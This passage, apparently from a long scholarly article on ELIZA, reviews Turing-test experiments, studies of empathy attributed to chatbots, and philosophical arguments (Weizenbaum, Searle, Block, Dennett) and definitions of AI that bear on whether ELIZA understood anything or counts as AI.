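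In the 2025 experiment, Jones and Bergen gave two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a detailed persona in some of the games. The prompt described an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't try very hard to seem human. In other games, the models were given only background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The version of ELIZA used was a Python program based on DOCTOR. All the programs paused before replying, as if they were reading and typing.

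| Program | Chosen as the human by students | By online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who cannot tell a program from a person should choose the program as the human about 50 percent of the time, but so would bored judges who guessed. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule out guessing, since attentive judges should be able to identify it as a program. Judges in both groups chose ELIZA significantly less than half the time, so evidently they were making an effort and the format gave them enough information to judge. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona more than half the time, and therefore more often than the real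 person.

Including ELIZA also tested whether the ELIZA effect could explain the models' success. If people take anything that answers them for a human, ELIZA should have done about as well as the language models. Both models with the persona did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups. Without the persona, the evidence against this explanation is much weaker, because LLaMa beat ELIZA only among the online participants, and neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

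This comparison shows that judges do not treat all programs alike. The ELIZA effect may still have played a part, because a convincing persona might provoke the same tendency more strongly than DOCTOR does. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, since the program has to seem more human than an actual person. But the strength of that argument depends on what judges look for. Judges most often gave reasons based on linguistic style, such as a typing error or a choice of words, and the persona prompt contains detailed instructions on style.

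ELIZA was also at a disadvantage because DOCTOR needs users who treat it as a psychiatrist, while Jones and Bergen's judges were looking for an ordinary stranger. The judges made small talk in 61 percent of games, and a stranger who answers every question with another question seems odd. Judges who gave this kind of reason, such as "always asks question back", tended to be right. DOCTOR would probably fool more people in a test where the human partners were also therapists.

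Judges still chose ELIZA as the human in 31 of its 133 games (23 percent), but some of their reasons have little to do with the ELIZA effect as Weizenbaum described it. One judge chose it because its replies seemed sarcastic, and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". A third, who was 87 percent confident, chose it because the other partner, who was in fact human, was so hostile that the judge hoped it wasn't a real person. These judges knew what current chatbots sound like and picked ELIZA because it sounded different. Nobody could have reasoned that way in 1966, so the 23 percent does not measure what happened to Weizenbaum's subjects.

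The same habit probably explains why GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. It can discuss far more subjects than DOCTOR, but without a persona it may have sounded like the AI that judges were expecting. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, where the two programs differ most. Some judges even took a lack of knowledge as a sign of being human, and they were often right. The test measures how human a program seems, which is not necessarily how intelligent it is.

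Jones and Bergen found no consistent connection between how accurate judges were and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. A person can know how a language model works and still be unable to tell which of two strangers is one.

### What people credit to a program they know is a program

Developers of companion and mental health chatbots usually make clear that the chatbot is artificial. *Beyond humanism* argues that deception is therefore a poor explanation of why people form relationships with these chatbots, as users know what they are talking to. Experiments that vary the label on a message can test how much that knowledge matters.

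Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives and then sent them a reply. The reply came from either an AI or another person, and was sometimes mislabeled. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but believing that it came from an AI made them feel less heard. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues used replies from a language model and told some participants that a person had written them. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them.

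The wording of a reply can make someone feel heard, but learning that a machine wrote it takes away part of that feeling. This fits poorly with Weizenbaum's talk of delusion, because someone deluded about the machine would not feel less heard after learning that it wrote the reply. However, these studies measured feelings and ratings of messages, and a person can call a message empathic, as one might call a greeting card warm, without supposing that its author felt anything.

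Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, asked about beliefs more directly. About two thirds of the 300 Americans they surveyed thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences, and people who used it more often rated the possibility higher. A survey taken at one time can't establish whether using chatbots makes people more inclined to believe this or whether people who already believe it use chatbots more. These answers are also harder to call an ELIZA effect than similar answers about DOCTOR would be, because nobody can settle whether ChatGPT has experiences by reading a short script.

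### Measuring a belief in understanding

*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* proposes measuring how far people overestimate a program's understanding by comparing how well they think it understood them with how well it did. The method is based on research into empathic accuracy, in which one person guesses what another was thinking or feeling and the researcher scores the guess against the other person's own account. If the second person also rates how well the first understood them, the difference between the rating and the accuracy score shows how far they overestimated the first person's understanding.

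DOCTOR never forms a guess about the user, so any user who thinks it understood her feelings is overestimating it. A language model can produce a guess about what a user feels, and the guess may be correct, so a researcher would have to measure its accuracy before saying that the user had overrated the model.

Weizenbaum claimed that some people went on insisting that ELIZA understood them even after he had explained how it worked. Testing this would require asking users what they believe after a conversation, explaining the script to them, and then asking again. Neither Jones and Bergen's experiment nor Colby's tests the claim, because Jones and Bergen's judges gave a single verdict on which partner was human, and Colby's judges read about somebody else's conversation. A researcher could also ask users to predict how the program would reply to a new sentence, before and after the explanation.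 Someone who expected DOCTOR to give a sensible answer to "My spoon is too big" would be overrating its abilities, regardless of how they felt about the conversation.

The tests were also too short to show whether people see through a program as they get used to it, or learn to avoid the questions that would expose it, as some of the ELIZA users Turkle watched did. Jones and Bergen's games lasted at most five minutes, and the interviews with patients in Colby's tests took 30 to 40 minutes. The users who complained when Woebot failed to check in had used it for much longer.

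## Whether ELIZA understood anything

Weizenbaum is known as a critic of AI, but in his 1967 article *Contextual Understanding by Computers* he wrote that the programs it described had "understood what they were being told". He meant this seriously. Much of the article explains what he thought understanding was, and the claim is modest on that account.

### Understanding for a purpose

Weizenbaum starts with how people understand each other. A listener interprets a sentence through what they already believe, which he calls a belief structure, a term he borrows from the social psychologist Robert Abelson. A belief structure comes from a whole life, and no two lives are the same, so nobody can recreate another person's thought exactly. To be certain that someone had understood you, you would have to see their entire belief structure, which would amount to sharing their life. He concludes that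 there is no total understanding and no completely reliable test of understanding.

Weizenbaum argues that when we say a machine understands, we must mean that it understands well enough for some objective. He thinks we already judge people this way, and that when we say they understand each other, we mean "to within acceptable tolerances". What is acceptable depends on the purpose. A pharmacist has understood a prescription if she hands over the right drug in the right dose, even if she knows nothing about the patient the doctor had in mind. A stricter standard, that a sentence must call up the same images in the machine as in the speaker, would imply that no person understands another.

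A critic can agree that people understand each other imperfectly and still reject this conclusion, because two people who half understand each other both know roughly what the words are about. If a machine doesn't know that at all, it wouldn't meet even a looser standard of understanding.

Weizenbaum writes that no rigorous test of understanding exists, but that we feel understood when the other person asks questions we think relevant and then answers our question or solves our problem. He thought the conversations in his article met these criteria. But these are criteria for feeling understood, and a program can produce that feeling without understanding anything. Garfinkel's students found random answers relevant to their problems, although answering a question correctly is much harder to fake.

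### Which program earned the claim

Weizenbaum makes his claim about "the programs" in general, and the article includes conversations with several of them. DOCTOR asks questions but never answers one or solves a problem. By his own account, it only maintained an illusion of understanding, so the claim does not seem to apply to it.

Weizenbaum's own account of understanding makes it awkward to deny that DOCTOR understood its users. If understanding only meant doing well enough for a purpose, DOCTOR would qualify, because one of its main purposes was to keep the conversation going, and it did. Weizenbaum doesn't say so, but his account needs to require a purpose that a listener can't achieve while missing what the speaker said. Keeping a conversation going doesn't meet that requirement, since people can do it without following what is said, as he knew from cocktail parties.

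One way to apply the restriction is to change what the user says and see whether later replies change appropriately. Suppose a user tells DOCTOR "My mother died last year" and then "My mother takes care of me". If these are her first two remarks about her family, the program prints TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, followed by WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU. It gave the same two replies in the published conversation, where the user had said only that she might learn to get along with her mother, so mentioning the death changes neither reply.

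The program that asked whether a ball was a sphere does use what the user tells it. If the user had given the ball a radius of 20 instead of 10, the program would have calculated an area of about 5,027 instead of 1,257. It didn't ask about the globe because the user had already told it what a globe was. It also passes the test Weizenbaum proposed in 1966, which was to draw valid conclusions from what it is told.

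The program still understood very little. It had no information about balls except what the user typed, and it first suggested that a ball might be a circle. If the user had given a radius for "a sorrow" and asked for its area, the program would presumably have made the same suggestion. It could connect names, measurements and formulas well enough to calculate areas, but it could do almost nothing else that people do with the word "ball". Weizenbaum compared the program to SIR, an earlier program by Bertram Raphael that specialized in storing and using relations of this kind, and wrote that the problem of machine understanding was "not yet solved".

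Edwin Taylor's script about synchronizing clocks is a harder case, because its questions depend on the method the student proposes, and one of them exposes a circular argument by the student. But Taylor had anticipated that mistake and written the question for it. The program followed the student's choices through an argument that Taylor had already worked out.

Weizenbaum also suggested measuring how much a conversation achieves by picturing it as a tree, in which each new topic branches off from an earlier one. Cocktail party chatter runs in nearly a straight line, because nothing anyone says affects an earlier question. Two physicists discussing an experiment keep going back to earlier points, and they have probably succeeded if they end up talking about what they started with. The published DOCTOR conversation is nearly a straight line by this measure. Only the reply to "Bullies." returns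 to an earlier topic, and the program printed it because a counter had reached 4.

### The 1976 book and McCarthy's review

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as humans. McCarthy's hostile review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, had taken this to be one of the book's main points, and the book is usually remembered as an attack on the idea that machines could match people. Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He had also written that it would be wrong to call something impossible for computers purely because we don't yet know how to do it.

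Weizenbaum argued that computers and people acquire their knowledge of the world through different experiences, a process he called socialization in both cases. He concluded that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien" to human intelligence in a certain range of human affairs. His argument allows for a computer that reasons better than any person, so McCarthy seems to have misread him.

The position is also less of a reversal than it looks, because the 1967 article already says that any two people have some basis for understanding each other in their shared experiences, such as having been born of mothers. A computer has no such experiences. Weizenbaum thought by 1976 that this difference mattered a great deal, but in 1967 he made little of it, writing that a machine dealing with ideas foreign to its purposes was no more handicapped than he was, as a man, in trying to understand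 "female jealousy".

His earlier example is a good objection to his later view. People learn a lot about experiences they have never had by talking and reading, so a different upbringing doesn't obviously rule out understanding. He could answer that people start from similar enough experiences of their own, and that a computer has none. ELIZA can't help decide between these views, because DOCTOR learns nothing from experience of any kind. It can store a user's remark that her mother died and print it back later, but it draws no conclusions from that remark, and it would draw none from a remark about magnetic tape either.

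According to the reply, McCarthy had also challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy knew through science that his children were his own. The example shows that people know important things without doing research, but not that a machine couldn't know them. McCarthy's confidence presumably rested on what he had seen and heard, and a machine could in principle have evidence of that sort.

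They also disagreed about machine therapy. Weizenbaum feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders while harming the patient in other ways. Understanding was not the main issue here, since his objection would apply even to a program that understood its patients perfectly.

The argument was bad-tempered. McCarthy attributed the book to "new left" politics and to struggles over appointments at MIT, and Weizenbaum called such tactics indecent. In September, five months after his reply, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Bruce Buchanan, another of the book's reviewers, that McCarthy seemed unwilling to modify his review, adding that he himself would say "correct" rather than "modify".

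A recent version of the 1976 view emphasizes what people do while they talk more than their upbringing. Suchman (2026) argues in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* that people work together to make themselves intelligible to each other as circumstances arise, and that machines still can't do this despite large changes in technology. DOCTOR certainly can't: if a user tries to clear up a misunderstanding by typing "No, I meant my sister", the program stops at the comma and prints ARE YOU SAYING 'NO' JUST TO BE NEGATIVE. The program with the ball does accept "no" as a correction and offers another interpretation, but only when the user is answering a question that Weizenbaum had provided for.

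### Judging by behavior alone

The argument so far has mixed what ELIZA printed with how it worked. Alan Turing offered his test as a substitute for asking whether machines can think, and its result depends only on the conversation. Many philosophers have read the test as defining intelligence in terms of behavior. The philosopher Ned Block adopts this reading in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in order to attack that definition. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

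He first objects to letting a judge decide. A judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd, or accept a mindless one because its tricks are good. ELIZA is his example of the second mistake. He calls it "totally without intelligence" but remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. He probably knew one of the copies, because he describes a program of two hundred lines in BASIC with a stock reply that isn't in the published DOCTOR script. He thinks it would be silly for the gullibility of judges to determine whether a machine thinks.

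Block therefore gives the behavioral view a better definition before arguing against the view. He defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The definition no longer depends on a judge or on anyone's skill at thinking of hard questions.

ELIZA fails by either standard. Jones and Bergen's judges usually recognized it as the program, and many of its replies aren't sensible. It would still fail if DOCTOR had to reply sensibly only to someone who keeps to the role of a patient, as Weizenbaum's subjects were told to do. The two remarks about the mother are just what a patient might say, and the second reply ignores the first remark.

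Bad behavior alone doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence. Block points out that an intelligent machine might act stupidly because it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests, just as a paralyzed person can think without being able to show it. ELIZA's poor answers can't be explained by hidden intelligence, because its code and the DOCTOR script are public and contain no better way of answering.

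### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers don't understand applies even to programs that behave perfectly. Searle (1980), a philosopher at Berkeley, directed it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* mainly at programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle adds that the same arguments apply to ELIZA.

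He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions about a story and the ones he returns are answers. The rules work so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

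Searle's Chinese room argument has three premises: a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, a person could follow any such rules without learning what the symbols mean, and a computer running the program has nothing relevant that this person lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives one of his two key claims as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", meaning that rules about the form of symbols don't give the symbols a meaning.

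The Chinese room thought experiment can be applied to DOCTOR by reversing the languages. A Chinese speaker who knew no English could run the script on paper by following instructions in Chinese. She would look for the shape MOTHER in a list, find the tag FAMILY next to it, and copy out the shapes the rule called for. She could do this all day without learning that any of the conversations were about families.

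Critics of Searle usually reject his premise that the computer has nothing the person lacks. According to their "systems reply", the man in the room is only part of a system that includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and work outdoors, and he would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that he would have two sets of abilities, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thinks this assumes what they need to prove, since their only reason for thinking the second set involves understanding is that it gives the right answers.

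The systems reply to the Chinese room argument is attractive when the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and DOCTOR's are not. Someone could memorize DOCTOR's script in an afternoon or two, and nobody would be tempted to say that a second mind had formed that understood the patients. So people who disagree about the Chinese room can agree that ELIZA didn't understand anything, and the argument adds little to the case against it.

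Searle's argument also applies equally to ELIZA and to better programs. He holds that DOCTOR, the program with the ball and Schank's story programs understand nothing, and that a program with flawless Chinese wouldn't either. One objection is that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees that it does for people, since he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But a computer's understanding, he writes, "is zero", like that of his car or adding machine. In his view, when we say that an automatic door knows when to open, we are speaking metaphorically and describing our own purpose in installing it.

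Searle and the Weizenbaum of 1967 really disagree on this point. Weizenbaum could say that the program with the ball understood enough to calculate an area. Searle would say it understood only in the metaphorical sense in which the door understands. If Searle is right, Weizenbaum's claim was harmless but had no bearing on whether machines understand as people do. Even so, the metaphor would fit the program with the ball much better than it fits DOCTOR, and Searle's argument does not explain why.

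### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's narrower conclusion is more useful here. He argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He allows that a machine could be intelligent, even if it worked very differently from a human brain. To make his case, he needs only one example of a machine that behaves perfectly but obviously isn't intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that looks up its answers. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who pick out every conversation in which everything one party says is sensible, and store them all in the machine. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine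 finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds those that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long Turing test.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation takes about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because if intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine that has this capacity without being intelligent refutes the definition.

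One objection is that the argument would imply that every machine is unintelligent, because programmers are behind everything a machine does. Block answers that building a machine that can solve problems is different from storing the solutions in it. If his machine prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but we can't judge his intelligence from it, because he is only passing on the grandmasters' moves.

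*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block's example doesn't refute the behavioral view. The outcome for ELIZA is the same, since both its behavior and its internal processes count against it.

Unlike a lookup table of this kind, ELIZA can produce sentences that Weizenbaum never wrote. It put together YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE from a template and the user's own words. Templates save an enormous amount of storage, because one template can serve for any number of sentences. But the good sense in the reply still comes from outside the program. Weizenbaum worked out in advance that people tend to go on talking when they hear their own statement repeated, and the user mentioned the boyfriend. Block himself suggested that a machine meant to converse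 only as well as most people might combine a fairly small store of conversations with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's.

The comparison also explains ELIZA's mistakes. Block's machine uses memory in place of intelligence, and it never fails because its programmers have foreseen every possible remark. Weizenbaum foresaw only about fifty keywords and a few sentence forms. ELIZA replies well to sentences he anticipated, but it can answer others with WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. In both cases the programmers did all the thinking beforehand, but this is easier to see in ELIZA because it makes mistakes. The Chinese room can't explain these mistakes, because Searle assumes that the room's rules are good enough to avoid them.

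By Block's argument, ELIZA's reply to "Bullies." is no evidence of understanding because of how the program produced it, though it looks like the work of a perceptive therapist and someone who judged by behavior alone might count it in the program's favor. The program with the ball does better by Block's standard. Weizenbaum gave it a method for combining facts, so the answer, 1256.6359, was not in the program beforehand. Block would probably want much more than this before he called a program intelligent, since he speaks of a "richness" of processing and mentions learning and general principles of problem solving.

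### Treating DOCTOR as a believer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different way to decide whether something has beliefs, most fully in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them, which he called taking the intentional stance. This last method works well for a chess program. If we assume that the program wants to win and sees that its queen is under attack, we can predict that it will move or defend the queen without reading its code. On Dennett's view, having beliefs is nothing more than being a thing whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in detail.

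To apply this to DOCTOR, suppose it is an attentive therapist who believes what patients say and wants to help them. The table compares the replies we would then expect with those the published script produces. Unless stated otherwise, we assume the user hasn't already triggered the same rule.

| What the user types | What an attentive therapist might do | What DOCTOR prints |
|---|---|---|
| "I am depressed" | Express sympathy | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED |
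| "I am not depressed any more" | Ask what has changed | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED |
| "My mother takes care of me", just after saying that she died last year | Ask about the contradiction | WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU |
| "Sorry", for the fifth time | Show concern or impatience | The same reply as to the first "sorry" |

The first prediction succeeds and the others fail. The second fails because the template allows any words between ARE and DEPRESSED, including NOT. The fourth fails because the list of replies to an apology repeats after four entries. Someone who reads the script gets all four right, word for word, in a few minutes.

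The intentional stance should predict what sort of thing DOCTOR will say next, though not its exact words, since we can't predict a human therapist's exact words either. It does this only when the user says something that Weizenbaum planned for. The more modest assumption that DOCTOR wants to keep the user talking works better, and correctly predicts a steady supply of questions. But it doesn't predict which question DOCTOR will ask or what would make one question better than another, so it gives us no reason to credit DOCTOR with beliefs about the user's depression or her mother.

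The intentional stance works better on the program that worked out areas. If we assume that it wants to find the area and doesn't yet know what kind of thing a ball is, we can predict that it will ask. If we assume that it remembers being told that a globe is a sphere, we can predict that it won't ask about the globe. We can make these predictions without knowing the code. They soon fail outside the subject, for instance when the user types "is" instead of "ist" in a German sentence and the program can't follow. Dennett was willing to attribute very simple beliefs even to a thermostat, so he could attribute a few to this program. Searle would again say that we were speaking metaphorically.

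### From "it does not understand" to "it is not AI"

The case that DOCTOR did not understand its users is strong, and it doesn't depend on settling these philosophical disputes. Concluding from this that ELIZA isn't AI requires the further premise that a program counts as AI only if it understands what people tell it, or is intelligent in the sense in which people are. People often skip this premise. Shrager, for one, says we can all agree that ELIZA was not intelligent.

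The name "artificial intelligence" doesn't settle whether a program must be intelligent to count as AI. "Artificial" can describe a real thing that people made, as in "artificial light", or an imitation, as in "artificial flowers", so we have to look at how people use the whole phrase.

If understanding means what Searle means by it, the premise that AI requires understanding excludes far too much. He argues that no program understands anything just by being a program, so STUDENT, chess engines and language models would all fail to be AI, along with ELIZA. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself. He has no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, as opposed to "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA as such a tool, to study how people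 converse.

The premise is more plausible if "understanding" has the sense Weizenbaum used in 1967, plus the restriction on purposes. A program would then be AI only if it took in what people told it well enough to do a job that depended on that information. This would exclude DOCTOR and include STUDENT and the program with the ball, so one program called ELIZA would count as AI and another would not. But the requirement is odd for programs that nobody talks to, such as one that recognizes faces in photographs.

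Either way, the premise is part of a definition of AI, and arguments about what ELIZA understood can't establish it. Block evidently didn't accept it. In the paper where he calls ELIZA "totally without intelligence", he writes "If we ever do make an intelligent machine", as though none existed yet, yet he also refers to the methods of "many AI systems" that already existed.

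## Definitions of AI used in research, applied to ELIZA

ELIZA counts as AI under some of the definitions AI researchers have used, but not others. It best fits definitions based on a program's techniques or the research that produced it, and least fits those that require a program to choose its actions well or learn.

### AI as a field of research

McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a summer project at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe any part of intelligence exactly enough to build a machine that simulates it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

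ELIZA belongs to this field because its subject is the use of language, the first item on that list, and because Weizenbaum wrote it at Project MAC, which McCarthy had helped to start.

ELIZA fits the proposal less closely if we consider what McCarthy and colleagues meant by using language. They speculated that people think largely by manipulating words according to "rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture". DOCTOR manipulates words according to rules, but none of them is a rule of reasoning. For example, the rule that turns "My mother takes care of me" into WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU doesn't produce a conclusion that follows from the original statement.

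The 1967 ELIZA comes much closer. The proposal suggests that forming a generalization means admitting a new word and rules by which sentences containing it imply other sentences. When a user told the 1967 program that a globe is a sphere, it gained the word "globe" and could calculate a globe's area from its radius.

Defining AI as a field doesn't settle which programs count as AI. AI researchers also created the programming language Lisp, which nobody calls an AI program. We could define an AI program as one that attempts a problem the field set itself, which would make DOCTOR a borderline case. Conversation in English was such a problem, but Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding", which is not much of an attempt at understanding. Still, the field's history includes shortcuts and failed approaches, so DOCTOR probably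 qualifies.

The proposal also lists randomness as a topic, based on the conjecture that a little randomness, guided by intuition, separates creative thinking from "unimaginative competent thinking". Even if that conjecture were right, a deterministic program could still think competently.

### Doing what would take intelligence in a person

Marvin Minsky, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, gave the best-known definition in 1968, calling AI the science of "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". An earlier version set the goal of building machines whose behavior people would call intelligent if they saw it in a human. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces that version to Turing's influence.

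Whether DOCTOR meets Minsky's definition depends on how we describe its task. A person needs intelligence to talk with a patient, but little more than the ability to read to look up words in a list and copy out a template. Describing the task by its procedure would disqualify every program, because a clerk could carry out any program's instructions by hand, even a chess engine's. So we should describe the task by its result, which for DOCTOR is a sensible reply to whatever the patient types. DOCTOR replies sensibly in the published conversation, but not to a remark about a spoon.

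The earlier wording gives a similar result. If a person had typed the program's half of the published conversation, a reader might well have called that person an attentive therapist, but a person who typed WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG would seem to be joking or unwell. DOCTOR behaves as that wording requires for short stretches, and their length depends on the user.

The programs Minsky gave as examples did more than this. His definition appeared in *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection he edited. The Computer History Museum lists its contents, which include the algebra program STUDENT, SIR, which stored facts and answered questions about them, and Thomas Evans's program for geometric analogy questions of the kind used in intelligence tests. Anyone can check whether these programs answered correctly, but DOCTOR's replies have no right answer, so it is harder to say that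 DOCTOR did the task at all.

Minsky disliked what ELIZA's imitators were doing by the 1990s. The entrepreneur Hugh Loebner had set up an annual contest in Turing's name, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. In 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone the publicity. Minsky clearly thought little of the contest as research, but we can't infer from this whether he would have denied that the entrants were AI programs.

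The main weakness of Minsky's definition is its breadth. Multiplying two long numbers takes intelligence in a person, so a pocket calculator would qualify as AI. Someone who uses this definition to call ELIZA an AI has to accept the calculator too, or explain the difference.

### Acting rationally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the most widely used AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which first appeared in 1995. They define the subject as the study of agents, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent does whatever it can expect to bring the best outcome, given what it has perceived and what its designer built in. In symbols, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

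EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a, e) U(o)

where e is its evidence so far, P(o | a, e) is the probability of an outcome o if it takes that action, and U(o) is how good the outcome is.

ELIZA is an agent in this sense because it reads lines of text and prints others, but the definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Russell and Norvig's simplest kind of agent, the simple reflex agent, picks its action by matching the current input against a list of rules. DOCTOR is close to that, but it also keeps a few stored remarks and place markers.

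Whether ELIZA acts rationally depends on the goal we give it. Suppose the goal is to keep the user typing. The DOCTOR script has four replies to a remark about a family member, one of which just repeats the family word, as in YOUR FATHER. If WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY kept 90 percent of users typing and the bare repetition only 60 percent, a rational agent would favor the question, except perhaps right after asking it. DOCTOR would still use the repetition every fourth time, because it doesn't estimate what a reply will achieve or check whether one worked.

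A program can be rational by this definition without calculating expected values. DOCTOR would be rational if Weizenbaum had foreseen every situation and written the best reply for each. He hadn't, and the program doesn't use evidence it has already received, such as that the user's mother is dead. So DOCTOR is an agent but a poor example of a rational one. The 1967 ELIZA does better within its subject, because it asks about a ball only when it lacks a fact it needs, then uses the answer to reach the result.

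No real program is perfectly rational, and the textbook includes reflex agents in AI. A reader could therefore put DOCTOR at the bottom of the scale instead of leaving it off.

### Skill at acquiring new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills. ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle benchmark he designed, quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system starts with, experience is what it has been through since, and generalization difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from those its priors and experience have prepared it for.

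Chollet does not define intelligence as skill itself because a developer can produce any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The replies that Weizenbaum added between drafts of the DOCTOR script made the program better at handling questions but no better at learning. Everything it can do comes from built-in knowledge, and a conversation changes only its stored remarks, its counter and its place in each list.

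ELIZA's teaching commands let a user add a skill in a minute, but the user has to work out the rule. Lane and colleagues, for example, had to correct the rank of their new keyword, "hi", themselves. The 1967 ELIZA could do a little more, since it could take in a fact or a function and apply it to new numbers, though Weizenbaum had supplied the methods.

DOCTOR does not meet Chollet's definition at all, but neither does a chess engine that never changes how it evaluates positions. Chollet was defining intelligence, not which programs count as AI. ARC Prize uses his definition to describe artificial general intelligence, a system that learns as efficiently as people do, and nobody has claimed that ELIZA is one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion"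 can be reduced to it.

Gonçalves reads Turing as setting a similar requirement, that a machine qualifies for his test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. This would rule out a program with scripted replies. His best evidence is a 1951 radio talk on educating a machine, in which Turing warns that someone could arrange the lessons so that they simply built up a structure decided on beforehand, and calls this "a gross form of cheating". Scripting the replies would presumably be worse. But Turing's 1950 paper also describes a machine programmed for the game that would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. Turing evidently hoped that a learning machine would pass, but it is less clear that he meant to disqualify every other kind.

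### AI as a family of techniques

Many people use "AI" to mean the methods of symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and hand-written rules, and machine learning, in which a program gets its behavior from data. This definition gives the strongest case for counting ELIZA as AI. Shrager traces ELIZA's methods to IPL, a programming language that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created in the 1950s and used for the Logic Theorist. IPL introduced list processing and symbolic computing. Weizenbaum adopted these ideas in SLIP, the list-handling routines he used to write ELIZA.

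Some of ELIZA's influences came from outside AI, however. Weizenbaum often drove to work with a neighbor, Victor Yngve, who had developed COMIT, a pattern-matching language for research on translation and linguistics. The 1966 article compares the 0 in ELIZA's templates, which matches any number of words, to the dollar sign in COMIT. ELIZA also lacks heuristic search, the technique that Newell and Simon considered fundamental to intelligence, in which a program tries many possibilities, starting with the most promising. Newell once told Shrager that efficient search was the only tool AI had. DOCTOR's procedure hardly counts as heuristic search, because it tries its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits.

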